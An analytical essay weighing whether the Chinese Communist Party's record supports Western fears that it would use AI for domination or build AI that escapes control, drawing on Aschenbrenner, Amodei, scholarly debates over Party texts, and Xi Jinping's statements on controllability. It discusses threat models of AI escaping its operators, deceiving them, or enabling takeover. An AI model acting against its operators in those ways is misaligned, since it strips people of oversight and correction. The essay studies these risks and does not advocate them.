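# Does the Chinese leadership's record support fears of AI-driven loss of control or domination?

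## The claims, and how evidence about intentions works

The United States and China build most of the world's leading AI systems, with China in second place. Since 2024 several American analysts, officials and company heads have argued that a Chinese lead would endanger everyone else. Some fear that the Chinese Communist Party (the Party), which directs the state and commands the armed forces, would use advanced AI to dominate other countries. Some fear that it would build systems nobody could control. Critics reply that the Party's record shows limited aims abroad and a strong dislike of anything it cannot command.

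Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* defines it similarly. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", so a Chinese document that uses it may not be about AGI. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' wishes in ways that people cannot correct or stop. Domination can mean that a government uses AI to impose its will on other states, or that it makes its rule at home impossible to remove.

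### The warnings

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling future AI systems, published a book-length manuscript called "Situational Awareness". In its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that authoritarians "could use superintelligence for world conquest, and to enforce total control internally."

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists, who could push military technology through decades of progress in a few years. In the Gulf War of 1991, a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let the American-led coalition destroy one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition dead against tens of thousands of Iraqis. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might give as great a military advantage, and might even let its holder find and disable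 an enemy's nuclear weapons. At home, he adds, robotic soldiers and police that obey one leader would end the risk of coups and uprisings, so this kind of dictatorship might never fall, although past ones always did eventually.

Little of this depends on China. Aschenbrenner says he does not know the Party's intentions, and he allows that it might behave responsibly abroad even with superintelligence, or might come to see AI as a threat to itself and stifle it with regulation. As evidence about China in particular, he lists the cult of Mao, the detention of about a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong, mass surveillance, the threat to Taiwan, Xi Jinping's indefinite rule, and the wish for a China-centred world order. Most of these concern people whom the Party rules or claims to rule. The reasoning resembles buying insurance, in that a modest chance of bad intentions is enough to justify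 racing if survival is at stake. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the thesis. That is a reason to check his argument, but it does not refute it.

Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The request appears in its 2024 report, in the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*. The programme would include multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a top priority rating for defence supplies. The commission defines AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what others call superintelligence.

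The word "dominate" also appears in the chapter, but with another meaning. The commission writes that China seeks to dominate emerging industries to keep its economy growing and to gain influence through trade. A country can dominate the battery industry without controlling any other government. The commission also attributes China's technology drives partly to fear of domination by stronger foreign powers, and lists preparation for a conflict over Taiwan among the current motives. In its key findings on AI, it covers Chinese chips, cloud computing, data, models and military applications, but names no Chinese programme to build AGI.

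Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, has set out the domination claims most fully. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, he ranks the actors he most fears could use AI to seize power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, ahead of democracies with strong AI, other undemocratic states with large data centres, and AI companies such as his own, because China, more than any other country, combines skill in AI, autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He fears that a military with a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for a vast number of expert-level AI systems, could outwit any state without one. He also fears that the same surveillance will take hold in autocracies that buy Chinese equipment. Finally, autocrats today depend on people who sometimes refuse orders, and he fears that AI could remove that check and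 make repression impossible to overthrow. He writes that such military power and such repression together could produce a global totalitarian dictatorship.

His later essays sharpen the military point. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he calls for slower progress, names loss of control among the risks, and adds that a company that declines to build the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader quotes his phrases "grave danger" and "militarily existential" and doubts that Beijing will negotiate with someone who talks that way. Anthropic's position is broader and milder. In May 2026 it argued that democracies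 must lead because the countries in front can shape the rules and norms for AI.

Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, and *China Daily*, a state-run newspaper, used that to criticize Amodei's September proposal. *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the newspaper described the proposal as an attempt to blunt China's advance. Much of the American support for racing involves no claim about Chinese aims. For example, *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins".

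### The contrary view

Critics dispute different parts of the warnings. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, and how a small edge in models would lead to military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* points to Amodei's concession that the Chinese people would suffer most from AI-enabled repression, and suggests that this makes the repression an odd reason for new American weapons.

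Arjun Panickssery's post "China Derangement Syndrome", on the discussion forum LessWrong, states the contrary view most plainly. Panickssery complains that people who talk about an AI race conflate several distinct threats. He thinks the fear that an AI-armed China would overthrow Western governments is unfounded, and supports this mainly by asserting that China has seldom attacked or subverted distant countries. He thinks Americans who expect Beijing to crusade for its ideology are projecting their own habits onto it. He grants that countries often turn aggressive once they become strong. He also fully accepts that the Party rejects limited government and controls business, speech and religion at home, so a good part of Amodei's case stands even if Panickssery is right about foreign policy.

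### Four claims that need separate evidence

The dispute is easier to judge once its parts have names.

- Coercion: with a large enough lead in AI, Beijing would force other governments to do its will, or overthrow them.
- Spread: Beijing would carry its model of rule abroad through exports, standards and influence, mostly to governments that want it.
- Permanence: the Party would use AI to make its own rule inside China impossible to remove.
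- Loss of control: China would build AI that escapes its operators, without anyone in Beijing wanting that.

The first three claims are about what the leadership wants. The fourth is about competence, caution and the flow of information, and even a government with modest aims could cause the outcome it describes. Aschenbrenner touches on this claim when he imagines China reaching superintelligence sooner because it is willing to be less cautious than the United States. Erich Grunewald makes a fuller case in a comment under a LessWrong post by Tomás B. (2025), *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*. He argues that voters, courts, a free press and non-profit groups in the United States can push a reckless project back towards responsible decisions, and that China has far fewer such checks.

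Evidence for one claim can count against another. The strongest evidence for permanence is the Party's determination to control every organisation and channel of speech in the country. That determination gives the leadership an obvious motive to shut down an AI system it cannot command, which lowers the probability of loss of control. But it may also make engineers afraid to report that a system is misbehaving, which raises that probability. Past disasters are the natural place to look for evidence of which effect is larger.

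If the Party's overriding concern is to stay in power, that fits the claim about permanence very well. It fits the claim about coercion less well, because foreign adventures put a regime at risk, though a leadership that saw foreign democracies as a danger to its survival might reason the other way. Sales of surveillance equipment support the claim about spread but barely support the one about coercion, since the customers chose to buy. The discovery of a secret crash programme to build superintelligence would make both coercion and loss of control more likely. The absence of such a programme would have almost no bearing on the claim about permanence, because a state can watch and censor its citizens with AI much weaker than AGI.

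The warnings are also in tension with one another. Aschenbrenner's permanent dictatorship needs robots that obey perfectly, and Amodei's conquering army needs AI that stays loyal to the generals. Coercion and permanence therefore require the Party to keep control of its machines, while loss of control means that it has failed to. One can fear both outcomes, but the same system cannot produce both at the same time, so adding the two together double-counts some of the danger. Bauschard raises a similar problem for the United States, asking why we should assume it would still control an AI strong enough to sweep aside every other source of power.

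### Who decides, and why outsiders see so little

Specific people make China's decisions, and it matters a good deal who they are. Xi Jinping is general secretary of the Party, chairman of its Central Military Commission and president of the state. His power comes from the first two posts. Under him, the Politburo has about two dozen senior officials, and its seven-member Standing Committee, which Xi leads, decides the most important questions. The State Council, headed by the premier, is the cabinet. Its ministries write plans and distribute money within the policy line that the Party leadership has set.

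Two other bodies bear directly on AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most important AI regulator, takes the lead on rules for AI services open to the public. It also regulates the internet, oversees online censorship, and serves as the office of a Party commission that Xi chairs. The Central Military Commission would give any orders to use AI in war. It commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which owes its loyalty to the Party rather than the state.

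Companies, rather than any of these bodies, train the leading models. They include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, and most are private firms. The commission writes of "ostensibly private" efforts, with some reason. Officials can refuse a licence, install a Party committee or summon a founder, and in 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, days before it was due. But the power to interfere with companies doesn't show that the state directs them. The DeepSeek founder's announcement that he is pursuing AGI is evidence about his own intentions, and about Xi's only to the extent that Xi knows, understands and approves. Likewise, a rule from the Cyberspace Administration shows what officials fear from chatbots that talk to the public, but very little about what the PLA is buying. Outsiders cannot say with confidence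 which body would halt a dangerous training run, though Xi would presumably have the last word on a matter of that importance.

The Politburo meets in private and publishes no minutes. Outsiders learn of some meetings, and of the Politburo's study sessions (closed lectures and discussions for the same officials), through short summaries from Xinhua, the state news agency. No opposition party questions ministers, and Chinese journalists risk prison if they pass on an internal document. Foreign specialists therefore spend much of their time comparing phrases across official texts. In the thread under Tomás B.'s post, Grunewald argues that censorship and state control of the media would make the world less likely to hear of reckless decisions or early accidents in Chinese AI, and he cites the suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19.

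Another commenter replies that the two countries are equally opaque, because leading AI laboratories publish little wherever they are. This is partly true of companies but much less true of governments. The American commission demanded an AGI race in a public report, which critics could attack the same day. A Chinese adviser with the same idea could put it in a memorandum to the Politburo that no foreigner would ever read. So the lack of any known Chinese order to race is weaker evidence that none exists than the lack of a known American order would be.

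### What behaviour reveals about aims

Outsiders cannot observe the leadership's intentions directly, so they have to infer them from its conduct. How strongly an action supports one set of aims over another depends on how many times more likely the action would be under the first than under the second. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, the odds on a hypothesis after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by that ratio.

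There are two hypotheses about Beijing's aims. If they are limited, it wants security, wealth and the territory it already claims. If they are wide, it would coerce governments far beyond that territory, and is hiding this until it is strong. The following example uses invented numbers, not estimates, to show how restraint affects the probability of each hypothesis. Each starts at 50%. A weak China would show restraint with 90% probability if its aims were limited, and with 70% probability if they were wide, since an ambitious but weak state has good reason to wait. After observing restraint, the probability of limited aims becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35), or about 56%. In this example, decades of peaceful conduct raise the estimate by six points. Each further year would not add another six, because the same weakness explains the restraint in every year.

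A costly signal is stronger evidence. This is an act or promise that would hurt a government that is pretending more than one that is sincere. Letting foreign inspectors into military data centres would be a fair example, since it would hurt a state with a secret programme far more than a state without one. Surveillance cameras do not qualify, even though they cost a great deal, because a government would buy them under either hypothesis. If a costly signal is 60% likely under limited aims and 20% likely under wide ones, seeing it raises belief in limited aims from 50% to 75%.

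The table adds two cases, in which the expected conduct fails to appear, and a second reader who begins as a sceptic.

| Observation (all figures illustrative) | Likelihood if aims are limited | Likelihood if aims are wide | Belief in limited aims, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint while weak | 90% | 70% | 56% | 24% |
| Aggression while weak | 10% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
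| Costly act | 60% | 20% | 75% | 43% |
| No costly act, though one was possible | 40% | 80% | 33% | 11% |

Aggression by a weak state is far more informative than restraint by one, so a single clear case of aggression can outweigh a long peace. Refusing to make commitments that require sacrifice is also evidence, and writers who count only what Beijing has done will miss it. The last column shows why the argument rarely ends. Two people can agree on every likelihood in the table, see the same sacrifice, and still reach 75% and 43% because they started with different beliefs. Speeches hardly matter in such a calculation, because a government can promise never to seek hegemony about as easily whether or not it means it, unless breaking the promise would later harm it.

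This method has a limit that more data cannot remove. Leaders' aims can change, and the warnings are about what leaders would do with a lead that no state has ever held. Predicting that from their present conduct requires an assumption about how power changes the people who gain it.

Loss of control calls for a different pair of hypotheses, that Beijing would notice a dangerous system and stop it, or that it would press on. In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, the commentator Richard Hanania asks why a state so ready to suppress possible harms has not tried to slow AI research. The Chinese version of one video-game trailer, for example, blurred out smoking and dancing, probably before any official had asked. China's leaders may doubt that AGI is near, may trust themselves to handle it, or may see the danger but fear falling behind more. Tom's Hardware reports that China's standards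 body and the Cyberspace Administration have warned that AI may go beyond human control, so ignorance of the danger is a poor explanation, at least for the regulators.

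## What Party texts say about China's aims in the world

The Party explains its goals in congress reports, leaders' speeches, newspapers and schoolbooks. Officials in distant provinces study these texts to learn what their superiors want, so the wording has consequences inside China. American scholars have read much the same texts and reached opposite conclusions. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan find a government mainly concerned with staying in power and holding its territory. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Joe Biden's White House, finds a long-term plan to displace the United States. The warning that Beijing would use a lead in AI to coerce distant governments is much more plausible if Doshi is right.

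### The case for limited aims

Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) used about 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches to challenge the view that China wants to dominate the world and expand its territory in *What Does China Want?*, published in the leading American journal *International Security*. They regard this view as conventional wisdom among both Democrats and Republicans.

Official statements differ in authority, so the choice of texts matters. *What Does China Want?* relies on the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee; speeches by Xi and other senior officials; and *Qiushi*, a magazine that publicises the Party's latest policies. It uses computer-assisted text analysis to track stated goals over time, and close reading to judge what the words meant in context. It concentrates on the expressions "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West", and "no intention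 to replace the United States".

The scholars sorted uses of the word "struggle" (*douzheng*) by what the struggle was against. The word overwhelmingly referred to domestic problems such as corruption, poverty and bad governance, according to a review that the China podcast Sinica published alongside its interview with them. Foreigners often hear a threat in the word, which has a Maoist past.

In *What China Doesn't Want*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) report that the line about East and West has appeared in only 32 *People's Daily* articles. They add that Xi often follows it by saying that China has no intention of changing or replacing the United States.

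The scholars also examined the 176 speeches in which Xi referred to the United States between 2012 and 2024. The dominant theme was cooperation, and words such as "engagement" and "development" accompanied the country's name more often than confrontational words did. They also closely read 290 speeches, in Chinese and in English, that Xi and two of his foreign ministers, Wang Yi and Yang Jiechi, gave between 2012 and 2025. They found no stated desire to be a hegemon that sets global rules alone. That is a demanding definition of ambition, because a government could want to be the strongest power in Asia, or to have a veto over what other governments do, without wanting to set global rules alone.

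Kang and colleagues conclude from this that China's aims are "unambiguous, enduring, and limited". They call the aims unambiguous because Beijing plainly cares about its borders, its sovereignty and its foreign trade. They call them enduring because almost every major concern goes back at least to the Qing dynasty of the nineteenth century, so Xi invented none of them. They call them limited because the list has not grown, although China's economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023 and many theories of international relations predict that a state's interests expand with its power. A 2011 government white paper listed the core interests as political stability, sovereignty and territorial integrity, the primacy of the Party, and economic and social development. Kang and colleagues say this list has not changed under Xi.

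Kang and colleagues therefore call China a status quo power, a state content with the main features of the international order, rather than a revisionist power, which seeks to change them in its favour. The label depends heavily on how Taiwan is classified. They count the island among the places that other governments have agreed, at least diplomatically, are Chinese. But Taiwan has governed itself since 1949, and the United States only "acknowledges" Beijing's claim without endorsing it. Readers who consider Taiwan a separate society of 23 million people will be less reassured that China's aims are described as "limited". The finding also doesn't ease concerns about the Party's rule at home, since AI that made the regime impossible to remove would serve the aims the study describes.

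### The letters of 2026

A year later the journal printed four letters about the study and its authors' reply in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026). Doshi, Jamie Gruffydd-Jones and Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou of the Swedish Defence University each wrote one letter. Andrea Ghiselli, head of research at ChinaMed, a project that receives support from the Italian foreign ministry, wrote the fourth with Todd Hall of Oxford.

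According to Minran Liu, who teaches international relations at the University of Queensland, Doshi criticised Kang and colleagues for choosing their evidence selectively (*We want to know what China wants*, Pearls and Irritations). As a result, Doshi argued, a missing statement of ambition too easily passes for proof that no ambition exists. Kang and colleagues' account of Xi's speech for the Party's centenary in July 2021 has this problem. They write that Xi did not call for hegemony or global leadership, and that he mentioned foreign policy only to oppose aggression overseas. But he also promised to build "a human community with a shared future" and to promote the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad. Both promises are foreign policy, though neither amounts to a bid for hegemony.

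Liu also asks the critics what evidence would change their minds if they count Chinese military growth, anger at American deployments and even fear of encirclement as signs of ambition. He thinks they often cite China's capabilities when the question is about its intentions.

Ghiselli and Hall argue, as Doshi and colleagues record, that counting mentions of "the United States" misses the euphemisms with which Beijing usually attacks it. Chinese officials often say "certain countries" or "hegemonism" when everyone present knows whom they mean. This matters a good deal for the 176 speeches, because if Xi names the United States mainly when receiving American guests and leaves it unnamed when complaining, the speeches that name it will be friendlier than his speeches about it as a whole. In March 2023 he accused "Western countries led by the United States" of containing and suppressing China,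 and foreign correspondents treated it as news because he so rarely criticized the United States by name.

A word count can mislead even without euphemism. The China Media Project, which studies Party language, points out that the two characters for "democracy" appear in quite different expressions in Xi's 2022 report to the Party congress. One is "democratic centralism", the Leninist rule that members obey decisions from above, and another is "the democratization of international relations", a phrase about power among states. It would make no sense to count both as mentions of democracy. Kang and colleagues did read passages in context, but a low count is ambiguous even then. The *People's Daily* might carry an idea in only 32 articles because the leadership cares little about it, or because editors know that foreign embassies read the paper.

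Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, welcomes the challenge to the consensus but raises the more basic difficulty that the data reveal only "what China says it wants". The study concedes that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty, but argues that they are at least what Beijing wants its own people to believe, since schools teach them from the primary grades. Gruffydd-Jones replies that what a government wants its citizens to believe is not the same as what it believes.

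Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter article defending the study, develops the schoolbook argument further. It argues that a message repeated to 1.4 billion people becomes politically harder to contradict openly, and so constrains the government even if it began as a deception. The article also objects to analysts who treat every hawkish statement as sincere and every peaceful one as a lie. That objection is fair, but the constraint looks weak in a country where the Party controls the press. Chinese propaganda turned the Soviet Union from an elder brother into an enemy in roughly a decade, and Mao received President Nixon in 1972 after more than twenty years of campaigns against American imperialism. A reader commenting on the article argues that few powers have announced a bid for hegemony in advance. Imperial Japan, for example, offered its neighbours a "co-prosperity sphere"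 against Western imperialism. The reader suspects that official Chinese writing would look much the same whether or not the leadership had secret ambitions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government with limited aims has a 95% chance of denying that it wants to replace the United States, and one with wide aims has a 90% chance. Hearing the denial would then raise belief in limited aims from 50% to just over 51%. The state broadcaster CGTN's approving report, *U.S. study challenges Washington's view of China's rise* (2025), illustrates that Beijing likes foreigners to hear the denial, though this does not make the scholars wrong.

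Internal documents should be better evidence than public ones, because leaders use them to instruct subordinates rather than to reassure foreigners. Those that have become public support parts of both cases. Kang and colleagues cite an internal speech of 2023 in which Xi praised China's economic record as a model for developing countries but stressed that they could not simply import it. The China Leadership Monitor, an American journal on Chinese politics, quotes him telling a law-enforcement conference in January 2014 that the balance of global power was moving "in a direction favorable to us", and warning of American discomfort as a result. Deng Xiaoping had told senior leaders in September 1989 that many people abroad wanted to harm China, and his successors repeated the warning. Because this fear is old and was expressed in private, it is probably real. Public documents also have some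 value. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) observes that Beijing designs its defence white papers to influence foreigners, but that they still contain insights into how it sees its own security.

Another objection accepts the study's main conclusion for the sake of argument. A passage that ChinaMed reproduces from the exchange, most likely from Ghiselli and Hall's letter, says that even if Beijing's goals have not changed, its "operational tempo and risk tolerance have risen" along with its capabilities. The critics accuse Kang and colleagues of seriously neglecting China's overt clashes with its neighbours, which "Borders, wars and coercion since 1949" examines. They add that an armed conflict over Taiwan would shatter the regional status quo. *China’s ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks*, a restatement by Kang and his co-authors published in Pearls and Irritations in January 2026,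 says that East Asian states show no particular fear of China, while the critics say that many of them are no longer as sanguine as the study supposes.

Chan (2026) argues in *The Defensive Aggressor* that China's objectives have hardly changed since 1949, but that Beijing now defends them more firmly and with more powerful tools. For instance, when American pressure pushed a Hong Kong company out of ports at the Panama Canal, Beijing summoned executives of Maersk and MSC, the shipping companies that had temporarily taken over the ports. Chan thinks China's leaders see such steps as defensive, while the rest of the world experiences them as coercion.

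This matters more for AI than the dispute over euphemisms does. A leadership can want to take an island for a century and not invade because an invasion would probably fail. If a large lead in AI made success look likely, the leadership could invade without any change in its aims. So evidence that China's goals have stayed constant offers very little reassurance to Taiwan, though it offers some to countries like Brazil or France.

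### Doshi's staged strategy

For *The Long Game* (2021), Doshi gathered decades of Party documents, leaked materials and leaders' memoirs. He ranked them by authority, placing leaders' instructions to the officials who must carry out policy above newspaper commentary and scholars' opinions. He then checked whether China's military, diplomatic and economic conduct changed at about the same time as the texts. He gives little weight to a new phrase alone, but thinks it suggests a strategy when coordinated changes in what the state buys, builds and joins follow it.

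Doshi argues that the strategy depends on how strong and how threatening the Party believes the United States to be. The end of the Cold War left China facing a single superpower, soon after the Tiananmen protests of 1989 had shaken the regime. Deng advised officials to hide their capabilities and bide their time, and China began what Doshi calls "blunting", or quietly weakening Washington's means of putting pressure on it. The financial crisis of 2008 convinced the leadership that American power was declining. In 2009 Hu Jintao, then the Party's leader, told China's ambassadors to "actively accomplish something", and Doshi says China moved on to "building" an order of its own in Asia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Review of Rush Doshi’s “The Long Game”* summarises his argument that Beijing used a little-known regional forum, the Conference on Interaction and Confidence-Building Measures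 in Asia, to start constructing a "Community of Common Destiny" with China at its centre.

Doshi dates the last change to 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union and Americans elected Donald Trump. He argues that China has since pursued "expansion", taking its order-building beyond Asia to "displace the United States as world leader". This part of the book is the most relevant to AI but has the weakest support. A review in Lawfare finds the claims about global ambition overstated and imprecise, and the evidence for a more assertive turn thin next to Doshi's analysis of blunting and regional building. One reason may be that memoirs and leaked speeches take years to emerge, so historians have better material on the 1990s than on the Xi era.

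The Party's congress reports, which carry more authority than any newspaper, contain large ambitions. The Asan Forum's *The Persistent, Soaring Ambitions of Xi Jinping’s “New Era”* reads them that way, starting with the 2017 report, in which Xi credits the Party with propelling China into a leading position in economic, technological and military strength. In the same report, Xi set the goal of China becoming "a global leader in terms of composite national strength and international influence" by the middle of the century. Kang and colleagues write that there is "little mention" of ambitions for global leadership in Chinese discourse, but this sentence is a serious exception. It is less clear than its English version suggests, because the Chinese describes a country that ranks among the foremost, which need not imply that others follow its orders.

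Translation errors have misled hawkish readers before. In a paper published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard examined a 2013 speech by Xi Jinping that a State Department report had used as evidence of China's imperial ambitions. He found that the department had misread the grammar of the crucial sentence. In context, Xi was talking about showing the superiority of socialism within China, not spreading it around the globe. Johnston argues that the error matters because the report's larger claims rested partly on it.

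Some specialists disagree both with the view that China has a fixed list of modest aims and with the view that it has recently turned to seeking world leadership. *China's Grand Strategy under Xi Jinping*, an article in *International Security*, finds Xi's strategy clearly distinctive but not a fundamental break with the one Chinese leaders have followed since the early 1990s.

### "The East is rising and the West is declining"

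Xi has used this line since 2021, and the two camps disagree about its meaning more clearly than about any other. Kang and colleagues say Xi is describing a trend, in which China's power grows while that of America and Europe shrinks, rather than stating an aspiration. They say leaders mostly draw a domestic lesson from it, that the state must become stronger to deal with problems of development.

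Doshi draws his conclusion from a companion phrase, "great changes unseen in a century", which he takes to mean the decline of the West. Party leaders began using it shortly before Trump's inauguration in January 2017, and within weeks it had appeared in dozens of speeches. It echoes the Qing statesman Li Hongzhang, who in 1872 lamented Western encroachment on China as the greatest upheaval in thousands of years. In Xi's version, the upheaval favours China. Doshi argues that the Party's judgement that the West is declining triggered a new stage, as its reassessments of American power did around 1990 and 2008.

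Doshi can accept that the line about East and West is a description, because in his theory descriptions of the balance of power come before changes of strategy. Kang and colleagues, who deny that stronger states always want more, can accept that Chinese leaders believe it. They disagree with Doshi about whether the Party's aims grow as it judges itself to be stronger, and the words cannot settle that. China's conduct after 2016 can help, although much of it, such as pressure on Taiwan or spending on ports abroad, fits both accounts.

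### From stated priorities to a far stronger China

Party texts are good evidence of what concerns the leadership now. Xi has limited time, and his subordinates take their instructions from what he talks about, so a theme that runs through speeches, newspapers and schoolbooks for decades probably reflects a real concern. Both camps agree that the Party puts its own survival first and believes the United States wants to hold China back. Internal documents match the public ones. In 2013, for example, the Party told officials to combat constitutional democracy, civil society and a free press inside China, in a circular known as Document Number Nine that later leaked. A hidden plan for world conquest would have to compete with these worries for money and attention.

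The texts are much weaker evidence about what the leadership would want with far greater power. The best argument that its aims would stay the same is that China's territorial claims did not grow between 2000 and 2023, even though its output grew about fourteenfold. But throughout that period the United States kept stronger armed forces and a network of allies around China, so the restraint may have come from weakness. In a similar case, American presidents had warned against foreign entanglements for a century before the United States, by then a leading industrial power, defeated Spain in 1898 and took the Philippines.

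In *What China Will Want*, Legro (2007) argues that a rising power's future intentions cannot simply be projected from its present ones. A country's leading ideas about foreign policy tend to last while they produce the expected results, and become vulnerable when results disappoint and a rival set of ideas is ready to replace them. On that view, a sudden lead in AI would matter partly because of how it affected debate inside the Party. Officials who had advised patience might lose to those who said the time had come to act, or they might cite the lead as proof that patience had worked. Liu doubts that the leaders have a grand plan for 2049, and suggests that they may not yet know themselves what kind of country China will become.

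## What Xi has said and promised about keeping AI under control

Xi Jinping has made only a few substantial statements about AI, most of them in private. His warnings have become longer and more specific since 2018, and in July 2026 he spoke of losing control of AI, for the first time as far as outsiders know. He has also assured American presidents several times that people will stay in charge of it. Nearly all of these statements required little of him, so they are weaker evidence than their wording suggests.

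### The study sessions of 2018 and 2025

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018. Xi said AI had a "lead goose" effect, meaning that other industries would follow where it led. He spoke mostly about catching up in research and putting AI to work in industry, medicine and policing. He turned to its dangers only near the end, when he asked officials to analyse and prevent "potential risks" and to make sure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable", according to DigiChina's translation of Xinhua's summary, *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018).

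The newsletter ChinaTalk reports that Party staff spend months preparing the lecture for each of these sessions with the chosen expert, and may rehearse it three times. Xi then states his own view. A new phrase in his remarks is therefore probably deliberate, though it may take years to have any effect. For example, the industry ministry's 2021 policy on blockchain quoted his remarks from a 2019 session on the subject.

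The second session on AI took place on 25 April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's models drew worldwide attention. This time Xi gave the dangers a full paragraph. In CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, he says AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and calls for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

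DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* collects specialists' reactions. In it, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, point out that the leadership had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented". They also note that Chinese ethics guidelines from 2021 already contained similar mechanisms, and that Xi named no particular technology or danger. Helen Toner of CSET notes that the summary does not mention large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let alone AGI or superintelligence. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was known for his work in computer vision.

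The same summary shows why foreigners find the Chinese vocabulary of control hard to interpret. Xi wants AI chips and software to be "autonomously controllable", which means that no foreign supplier can cut off China's access to them. A few paragraphs later he wants AI itself to be controllable, which might mean that people can correct it, that it produces nothing politically embarrassing, or both. Anyone who counted uses of *kekong* ("controllable") to measure concern about AI safety would therefore include remarks about American chip sanctions.

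ChinaTalk also observes that each session came about two and a half years after a famous breakthrough. The first came after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and the second after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, and the leadership surely discussed AI in between. But if the Party's top leaders usually need that long to settle on a message, it could easily come too late for a technology that changes in months.

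### "Technology out of control"

In 2026 Xi returned to the subject much sooner. On 30 January the Politburo studied "future industries", including nuclear fusion, quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces and AI-powered robots. On risk, Xinhua's summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), contains only a routine instruction to "guard against related risks".

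Four months later the Party magazine *Qiushi* printed the speech in full as *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* ("Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries"). In this more specific version, Xi (2026) tells officials to prepare for new kinds of risk and names three: technology going out of control (*jishu shikong*), ethical lapses and the misuse of data.

The summary left out Xi's January mention of loss of control. Only summaries of the 2018 and 2025 sessions are public, and they could have similar omissions, so Toner's observation that the 2025 text doesn't mention AGI is weaker evidence than it seems.

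The January speech is also better evidence of sincerity than anything Xi has said to foreigners. He was talking to the Politburo, with no outside audience, and Xinhua left the phrase out of its first report. Still, *Qiushi*'s editors may have revised the text before printing it, and the phrase is only four characters in a speech that covers fusion and quantum computing as well as AI.

On 8 July Xi told China's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". The research firm Trivium China, in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), summed up the change of tone as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Zheng, the 2025 lecturer, had already used the same image for AI.

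Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, an annual event he had never before attended in person. He called for AI to be a "trusted tool for humanity" that remains under human control, and said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, official English text). China's Global AI Governance Initiative had already included the demand for human control in October 2023, but applying the term *shikong* (loss of control) explicitly to AI was new.

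In the Chinese version of that passage, Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their safeguards against losing control of it, where the English version has only "constantly". In the same sentence, he also says that governments must gauge the extent of regulation more precisely, which a Chinese official could take as a warning against regulating too much. Xi wants AI to be a "fine steed" that runs both fast and steadily.

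### What the Shanghai speech may mean

Xi also asked governments to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks" (*neisheng he yansheng fengxian*, literally risks "born from within" and "derived"). "Inherent" most naturally means risks that come from the system itself, as when a model behaves unpredictably or deceives the people who run it. "Secondary" risks would then come from AI's use and its effects on society, such as fraud or mass unemployment. Misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, would be an inherent risk, but so would a model that invents false answers or has a security hole, and Xi gave no examples.

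Specialists commenting in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* disagree about how much to read into the speech. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a research institute in Berlin, says it contains Xi's first known mention of loss of control of AI in particular. She thinks the distinction between inherent and secondary risks is one sign that he may worry about flaws in the models themselves. But she doubts that China's leaders mean the same thing by loss of control as Western safety researchers do. The day before the speech, the Party's leading theory journal ran an essay suggesting a broader idea of human control, in which people keep their own judgement and power in an age of AI. A society could lose that kind of control by handing too many decisions to machines, even if the machines always followed instructions.

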